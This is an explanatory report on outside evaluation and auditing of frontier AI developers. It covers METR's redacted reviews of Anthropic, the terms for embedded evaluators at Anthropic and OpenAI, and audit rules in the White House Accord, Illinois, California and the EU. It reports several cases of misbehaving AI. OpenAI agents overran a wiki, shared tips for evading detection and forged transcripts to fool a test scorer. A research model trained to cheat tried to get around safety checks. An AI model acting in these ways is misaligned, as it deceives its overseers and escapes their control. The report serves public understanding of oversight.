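METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR could disclose the removals and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

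Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

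The safety reason is plausible, because a list of the most effective methods would be very useful to a rival. Keeping that list private would also be very useful to Anthropic, especially since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence would still have been redacted if safety had been the only consideration.

Despite the redactions, METR published its estimate of a doubling, which was embarrassing for Anthropic because Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had just called on the industry to slow down. But the redactions prevented the public from checking the estimate, and METR acknowledged that people had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

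Anthropic's redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR found no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and thezvi noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of them. Readers therefore have to trust METR on a question it was unsure about. thezvi endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and argued that Congress should ask for the full report.

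### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version, which differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

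The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV. METR needed the private version to show how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two.

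In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic returned to the subject in September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, saying it had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. Six weeks later METR announced roughly a doubling, which seems to contradict the card.

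However, METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent pace of progress with its earlier pace, whatever the cause, while Anthropic's statement covers only a lasting increase due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, which is 0.9 times the old rate. On that guess, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the old rate, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is above 1.5 and below 2.

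That sum does not prove Anthropic right. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4, well above a doubling, and the 80 per cent is only a guess. METR also had later data than Anthropic had in September, including results from a model that finished training in September or October. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not count herself among the study's team, read its findings alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

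### The chemical and biological chapters

METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio is a more natural outside reviewer for those claims, but UA.News reported that it needs permission to publish, so the public may never see its narrow reviews at Anthropic. METR has at least shown readers which parts of an argument it rejected in its reviews.

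In August, Anthropic revised one of its claims in this area by raising its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The new rating, which it also applied retroactively, was still no higher than "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the change followed the company's disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content.

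A reviewer who had read only the chapter might easily have missed that fault, since a written argument can be sound even when the safeguard it describes isn't working. Finding the fault would probably have required checking records of what the classifier had screened, which is much closer to the work METR and Redwood did on OpenAI's monitoring system.

### What Anthropic changed after the reviews

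METR's May review led Anthropic to plan some small corrections. Anthropic was to clarify that one employee had never directly answered the main survey question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. On 27 April, METR had sent the company two versions of the review, one about the report as it stood and one that assumed the edits METR expected. With those edits, METR no longer had any complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. Both versions still included METR's doubts about the reasoning and its verdict that the evidence was inadequate.

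METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original version, and promised another review if Anthropic's final text differed in ways that affected METR's opinion. METR lists no such review among its posts up to November, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic made the expected edits or none at all.

METR had handled Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in the same way. It reviewed the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. In both cases the company could respond to criticism before most readers saw it. This probably makes the final text more accurate, and publishing both reviews keeps the original mistake on record.

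Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the May review entirely, which is more power than it needed to correct errors. It did not veto the review or redact any of it. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

The August report moved partway towards METR's position. It addressed how much AI was speeding up research, which METR had said was missing in February, although Anthropic may have planned to include this anyway. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction", according to ai.rud.is.

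METR's criticism tends to arrive after Anthropic has developed newer models. Its May review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed and was more capable than Opus 4.6. Its November verdict on Anthropic's August report came 12 weeks after publication and concerned the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic had finished training at least two more by the end of October. A reviewer can therefore be right that a threshold has plausibly been crossed, but too late to affect the models the company trains next.

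Anthropic did not dispute METR's November findings. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that the company would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks". The analysis would cover how the company stood in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its risk thresholds. Anthropic does not appear to have published it by late November 2026.

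## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: access, redactions and the right to publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and its six days at OpenAI were separate projects, each with its own terms. On 12 September 2026, in an essay calling for slower progress in AI, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to permanently embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic published its terms a month later. In between, the companies and the evaluators argued mostly about who would control what the evaluators published.

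### The role Amodei proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives embedded evaluators three jobs: verifying that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess alignment in both finished models and their training process. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic promised this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

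Claim verification can cover a company's daily practices as well as what it publishes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. The rest of his plan depended on these checks, because he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and a company that slows down will want to know that its competitors have too.

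Amodei also admitted that Anthropic's own disclosures were not enough. The company's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, had not seen anyone at Amodei's level concede this so clearly. Anthropic's August risk report was a later example, because only the private version showed how close the company's own estimate was to a doubling.

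The case for letting evaluators report incidents rests on how the public learned of recent ones. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share tips for evading restrictions and detection. OpenAI kept quiet about it, and the public heard only after independent researchers had found it. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have reported it sooner if someone at the company had noticed it and told her.

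Access to the training process would also help evaluators find out where such behaviour comes from, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do.

Alignment is the vaguest subject on Amodei's list. CNBC reported that staff from Accenture's Faculty would assess whether models behave in line with human values, which could in principle cover a model's answers about abortion as well as its attempts to break into computers. But Amodei's evaluators would only report what they found. They could not make Anthropic retrain a model or withdraw a document, so the role he described gives them no control over content.

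Ball objected that the role was too narrow. On 1 September Anthropic had published research on a model it deliberately trained to cheat, using 80 training environments with known loopholes. The researchers put this model into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gave it a hard mathematical proof. It tried to get around the safety checks in 38 per cent of sessions under one prompt and 86 per cent under a more aggressive one. The model they had started from tried this in 0 and 2 per cent respectively. Ball then read the security page for Claude Code users and found warnings about outside attackers, but none about the model itself working against the checks.

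Ball accepted that the cheating model was a research exercise and that nothing in the study showed the ordinary product behaving this way. She objected that knowledge stays in research papers and internal documents while users get less of it. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to notice this, but Amodei's description does not clearly make it part of the job. Instructions for users are neither an incident nor a safety commitment, so a company could reasonably tell the evaluator that they are out of scope.

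METR had wanted something like Amodei's promise for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and free computing credits. It argues that evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access. Amodei's promise, made in an essay, is not a formal arrangement. In November, after Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, as one of five principles for legislation.

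### The argument over publication rights

When Anthropic announced the work with Faculty in September, it said no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. That left the terms to private negotiation, in which the companies' opening position differed greatly from their public one.

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

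Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to familiar evaluators that they would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to it while they learned how its models work.

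OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But a company that can remove all confidential information has little need to approve the rest, and in the Hugging Face investigation OpenAI could remove almost anything that was not already public. Reuters had also seen a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

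The companies worried most that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, which even an honest evaluator could do. A METR researcher worked inside OpenAI until 11 August, and METR staff started work inside Anthropic the next day. If an evaluator learns at one company that an expensive training method has failed, and a month later asks engineers at another why they are still using it, the question alone could save the second company a lot of money.

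The companies have a better argument for redactions where publication itself could be dangerous. The best example is the "roadmap" for faster AI development that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic did not want to give other developers. A company that cared only about safety might cut the same evidence here as one that cared only about profit.

However, such a roadmap would also be the best evidence for METR's conclusion that Anthropic had sped up. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk leads to disputes and redactions. The trade-secret argument is weaker for other material. Disclosing a faulty monitoring system or a delayed response to an alert would embarrass a company but would not help a competitor build a better model.

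One of Reuters' sources described two measures under discussion to prevent leaks. The first would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would be a serious problem because the field has only a few dozen of them. It would also prevent an evaluator from comparing companies. Under the second, company employees would watch evaluators work, which would make it hard for anyone to speak to the evaluators in confidence.

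METR published its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to disclose any redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR did not ask for an end to redactions.

### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees would have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team would not see customer data, legally privileged information (broadly, confidential dealings with lawyers) or model architecture (a model's internal design).

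Other evaluators would get less. Anthropic was developing three tiers, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
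| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among these categories. They may also include details of training and computing power, since Clubic reported that Anthropic regards these as trade secrets.

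A closed list of grounds for redaction limits what a developer can remove from an inspector's report. Suppose an inspector finds that one group of computers at Harrow, an invented developer, had no monitoring. If the contract protected all confidential information, Harrow's lawyers could strike out that passage just because Harrow had never published the information. Under a closed list, they would have to show that the passage was customer data, privileged advice or a detail of a model's architecture, and it is none of these. They would have a stronger case if the list also covered information useful to attackers, and how much they could remove would then depend on how that category was worded.

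If METR thinks a cut is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. This deters unjustified cuts somewhat, because journalists and legislators would want to know what the company was hiding. But readers couldn't tell who was right, and Anthropic could accept a day of bad press. The objection is most useful if METR also says which of its conclusions depended on the missing passage. METR did something similar in its updated review of Anthropic's February report, where it tried to mark every place that non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

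METR also accepted restrictions. Binding agreements cover the six team members, who work separately from the rest of the organisation, so even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see their work. This should reduce leaks to competitors, but it also prevents most of METR's experts from checking the team's reasoning before it publishes. That is a loss, because METR's staff disagreed about its estimate of Anthropic's pace.

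### What the three exclusions cost

Most employees at a technology company probably can't read customers' data or lawyers' letters either, so the exclusions don't obviously contradict the promise of employee-like access. Their effect on an inspector's work varies widely.

METR has no access to customer data, so it can't read ordinary people's conversations with Claude. This protects users' privacy and makes it hard for METR's mandate to expand into judging what Claude tells people on lawful subjects. But it may also prevent METR from checking safeguards that work on real conversations. For example, an inspector would need to see the conversations to learn what got through during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier.

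The exclusion for privileged material could be wider than it sounds. Companies often ask outside lawyers to manage the investigation of a serious incident, and in the United States, work done at the lawyers' direction can be privileged. If Anthropic did this, as OpenAI partly did after the Hugging Face attack, METR might not be allowed to read the most thorough account of the incident. The six could still interview the engineers and read the original logs, but they would be repeating work the company had already done.

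According to Clubic, Anthropic excludes architecture from what the evaluators can see because it fears leaks, as they may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

A model's architecture can matter a great deal for safety. Much monitoring of AI agents relies on reading their chains of thought, and it would become much less useful if a developer built a model that did more of its reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read. An evaluator would want to know about such a change before training started. She might not know to ask about it, and under Anthropic's terms she would be told only if the company decided it was important enough.

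### The evaluators Anthropic chose

According to Clubic, Anthropic set four requirements for its evaluators. They must have deep expertise, including an understanding of how an evaluation can go wrong when a model only pretends to be aligned. They must be independent, by which Anthropic means that they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. They must also have access that extends to training and safeguards, and be free to publish.

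Anthropic's first two partners do not meet all of these conditions. SecureBio cannot publish without approval. Faculty is paid by Anthropic, and Accenture has a sales partnership with Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives receiving funding as an example of what would disqualify an evaluator, and on that reading Faculty should not qualify. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fee, but it is helping to sell Claude and so has a reason to want Claude to look safe. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, and it acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

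SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. If SecureBio wants these, it has a reason to be lenient, because Anthropic will decide whether to grant them.

Starting this way is defensible, because a new evaluator may misunderstand what it sees, and a careless report on biological weapons could do real harm. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous risk report, so the need for approval has not blocked all publication. Anthropic could remove most of the worry by setting in advance what an evaluator must do to reach the next tier, such as completing one review without a security breach.

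METR funds its own work at Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it has older ties to people close to the company. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2022, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. The grants are several years old and are not evidence against METR's findings, some of which have embarrassed Anthropic. But they give a sceptic a fair reason to want a second evaluator without such ties.

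Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. The usual worry is that a company will pick a lenient evaluator, but its choice also determines much of what the review will cover, even if the evaluator is strict. METR specialises in loss of control, so a company whose only highest-tier evaluator is METR will get close attention to rogue agents and much less to biology. Anthropic may eventually broaden its group of evaluators, as it was also in talks with Hugging Face.

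In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports, and thought Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

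METR's earlier study of Anthropic's pace of development took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Six people who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for roughly ten such studies if they do nothing else. That could cover the main claims in one or two risk reports, but it would leave no time for monitoring training or following up incidents.

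Even so, Krell's point is mostly about how to read a favourable report. The review of OpenAI's monitoring system needed only two people, so a small team can find serious faults, but it cannot establish that there are no others. METR would find it difficult to add people, because placing six staff at each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would take more than half the organisation.

### OpenAI's pledge and the three dismissals

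Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to slow down, and said that OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI then set out the principle that companies and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that evaluators should control their findings, but that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

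A few weeks after the pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

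OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors, was finalising contracts with them and would announce details in the coming weeks.

Both accounts may be partly true. An employee who tells an evaluator something the company considers secret may be both breaking a rule on sensitive information and helping a safety review. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, with whom, and what OpenAI's rules allowed, but neither side has made enough of this public.

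OpenAI's statement shows that its contracts with the evaluators were unfinished when it dismissed the three. Staff therefore probably had no settled rule about what they could tell an embedded evaluator, and a cautious employee without such a rule would say nothing.

This would badly weaken an inspection, because an inspector can only ask for records she knows about. The Hugging Face investigators got most of their transcripts only because they thought of a way to test whether the set was complete. One engineer willing to say "there are a lot more of these" could have saved them two weeks. Many faults have no such test, so the inspector depends entirely on someone mentioning them.

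Even an inspector with full access to a company's systems would need to question staff, because records also rarely show why people acted as they did. A log can show that OpenAI's on-call team let the test run continue on 27 June, but not whether anyone disagreed or feared getting into trouble for stopping it.

An embedded evaluator can often learn the most from the people who wrote the company's own safety documents. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches and led the writing of the system card for its Astra model. He resigned in the same week as the dismissals, according to thezvi, and argued publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that new rules alone would not fix their culture. Somebody in his position knows what earlier drafts contained and who asked for changes. If such people feel able to talk only after they leave, an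 embedded evaluator will hear their concerns no sooner than the public does.

It is also hard for evaluators to tell when staff are keeping quiet out of fear. Interviews go smoothly and turn up little, just as they would at a company with nothing to hide, so an evaluator may report in good faith that she had full access and found no serious problems.

METR's proposal for private interviews would help, but it conflicts with the idea of having employees observe embedded teams, because an observer brought in to prevent leaks would also see everyone who talked to an evaluator. Anthropic's encouragement to share information is better than nothing, but it does not protect anyone from dismissal.

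Companies need to be able to punish leaks. If talking to an evaluator excused everything, an employee could copy a secret training method and claim to have been raising a safety concern. A written rule could solve most of this problem by allowing staff to tell embedded evaluators anything relevant to the evaluators' mandate, through agreed channels, and forbidding the company from punishing them for it. The evaluators would already have promised confidentiality, so the information would go no further until the company had its usual chance to redact it. The rule would not protect an employee who sent the same files to a journalist or a competitor.

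By late November OpenAI had agreed terms with METR and Apollo Research for their narrow first assessments. These are useful, but an evaluator with one training run to examine, as METR has, cannot follow a concern from one project to another as an employee can.

### Does the access match the promise?

thezvi called the commitment to embedded evaluators excellent, but argued that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". On this view both companies are doing something good by letting evaluators in, yet neither is giving them the full employee-like access it promised. Even a company that means well has intellectual property to protect, and this makes real access expensive and annoying.

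The criticism applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Altman promised employee-level access, but two months later OpenAI had agreed to a set of limited assessments. OpenAI may widen them, since METR's assessment is only the first under the agreement.

Anthropic has kept more of its promise. METR's team has desks, laptops and internal tools, and Anthropic cannot block the team's conclusions. If Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see the architecture of its models, METR's lack of access to it is the clearest shortfall. The promise of evaluators at every frontier developer "permanently" is also weak until a law requires them, because a company that volunteers for inspection can later withdraw.

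The right to publish is harder to assess. Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, but a company can keep that promise and still remove most of the evidence for the findings. This happened to METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development, which came out after the new terms.

Anthropic could cut so much because the terms of that study allowed it to remove any non-public information. METR began the study in August, two months before Anthropic announced its closed list of categories, so it is not a fair test of the October terms, but it does show where disputes over those terms are likely. Anthropic could make many of the same cuts and stay within its agreement if the closed list covers details of training and computing power. If the list covers only customer data, privileged advice and architecture, most of the evidence removed from this study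 would probably have to stay in.

METR has said that its report as an embedded evaluator will be open about the scope of its work, its access and any other limitations. It had already published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, according to its publications list. The October terms will be tested more severely when the six find something that Anthropic badly wants to keep private but that fits none of the categories listed in the terms.

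## Audit duties in writing: the White House Accord, US state laws and the EU

METR's terms at Anthropic and OpenAI are private agreements, and either company could decline to renew them. In 2026 governments began to put outside audits into public agreements and laws.

On 29 September President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise about how companies will check their own models. Illinois had already passed the first US state law that makes large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year. California passed SB 813, which lets the state designate expert auditors, and AB 1405, which makes auditors register. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models itself, and a voluntary Code of Practice commits its signatories to outside evaluations.

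The table compares these texts by the six parts of a mandate. An additional last row shows whether an auditor acting under each text could judge a model's answers to political questions, such as those about abortion or a candidate.

| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Compliance with rules on safety frameworks, reports and risk statements | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the Act; systemic risks | Four listed systemic risks, plus others the company identifies |
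| Access | No rule | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | The model, including source code | Adequate access for testing |
| Period covered | No schedule | Every year from 2028 | Left to the contract | Whenever the Commission opens an evaluation | Each new model, with exceptions |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the board | The company, then the state and the public in redacted form | The audited company | The Commission | The company and the EU's AI Office |
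| Right to publish | No rule | The company publishes a redacted copy | No rule | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Evaluators, within confidentiality agreements |
| Power to compel a remedy | The board committee | None for the auditor; the attorney general can seek penalties | None over the developer | The Commission can require fixes, fine a company or have a model withdrawn | None for the evaluator |
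| Political answers? | Only if the company includes them | No | Only if another state law covers them | Possibly | In part, through "harmful manipulation" |

### The Accord's four layers

Dario Amodei signed the White House Accord for Anthropic and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, alongside the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

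Each company promises four layers of checks. It will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It will assign an internal team to make sure these controls work, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether they do. It will also set up a committee of independent directors, who receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes the problems they find.

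The Accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas for the controls to cover. It also commits companies to ensuring that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which is what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs its monitoring software to check a tenth of what its agents do, an auditor who finds that it reliably does so could give it a clean report, because the Accord sets no minimum. The auditor could still catch faults the company did not know about, such as the gap METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring system.

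The company also chooses the auditor. The Accord does not define independence or set a standard of expertise. As Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord*, the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single way of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so a common standard may come later, but the companies under audit would be writing it.

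The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but the Accord does not require anyone to publish an audit report or disclose who the auditor is. It also gives the auditor no right to see particular records or question particular staff, and it sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Anthropic's October terms with METR are much more specific about access and publication.

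The board committee is the Accord's most useful addition. METR can tell Anthropic's managers that a safeguard is broken, but the published terms don't oblige anyone to repair it. Directors can instruct managers, and under the Accord the directors are supposed to follow up. But the committee's value depends on the information it receives. OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' early message board, so a committee that relied on their reports would probably have missed it too.

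Under the Accord, an auditor could examine a model's political answers only if the company asked. "Alignment" is a loose term and the list of areas is open-ended, so a company could set up a control to keep its model politically neutral and ask the auditor whether it works. The auditor could not make the company change an answer. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law one day, and a legislature that did so would have to decide whether to keep the list open-ended.

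### Illinois: an annual audit against the company's own framework

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the audit requirement takes Illinois a significant step beyond California and New York, whose laws on frontier developers cover transparency, safety and reporting.

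The audit duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades the company's oversight.

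The state therefore chooses the topics, and the company writes most of the rules. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail, but does not have to say whether the company's thresholds are sensible. METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report used the wrong threshold for automated research. An Illinois auditor could find that Anthropic had applied that threshold faithfully without considering whether it was the right one.

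DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as one of compliance with the law's section on frameworks. That section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, the auditor must therefore also check whether the company has made any such statements. This would make claim verification, which METR now has to negotiate, an annual legal duty.

**Who can be the auditor.** The law requires the auditor to have experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer may pay the auditor, but payment may not depend on a good result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. This clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether Accenture's sales partnership with Anthropic or METR's free use of developers' models would count as a financial interest.

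The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the law. Unlike Anthropic's terms for METR, the law does not list excluded subjects. The company can make her work on its premises, restrict her note-taking and forbid her to take copies. These restrictions seem reasonable for model secrets, but they would make it hard to analyse records on the scale of the Hugging Face investigation. The access clause does not mention interviews.

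The auditor gives the report to the company, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company may redact trade secrets, anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, and anything another law requires it to withhold. It must describe each kind of redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted.

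Illinois officials receive the redacted copy too. They can ask for access to the report, but the law lets the company keep its redactions when it responds. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The law should have given officials a clear right to the unredacted report, because they need to know what was removed to decide whether a redaction is justified.

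METR's voluntary terms give it more freedom to publish than Illinois law gives an auditor. METR can write its own report on Anthropic and object publicly to redactions, whereas an Illinois auditor has no separate right to publish, and the company can bind her to confidentiality. Illinois law also explicitly allows redaction of trade secrets, so if it had governed METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development, Anthropic could probably have removed much of the same evidence.

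After a bad report, the auditor can make recommendations but cannot impose them. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, these maximums equal 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. They would be negligible for OpenAI or Anthropic. If redactions left it readable, a published finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

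All of these duties depend on the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

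A political answer fits none of these, so an auditor would have no legal basis for marking a company down for its model's answers about immigration. She might read answers about nerve agents to check whether the company's filters work, but even there the law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

Precise wording can leave incidents out, though. Illinois also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the attack on Hugging Face might not have counted. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The best argument for including it is that agents tampered with their own transcripts, since the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have argued that small forgeries aimed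 at a test scorer did not.

From 2027, companies will have to file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model there. This condition on doing business does not depend on passing the audit. The Illinois General Assembly provided for a federal law to replace the Illinois duties only if the federal rules include equivalent incident reporting and equally strict independent audits. The Accord would not qualify because it has no rules on incident reporting.

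### California: rules for auditors, without a duty to hire one

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, set up official lists of auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not license auditors.

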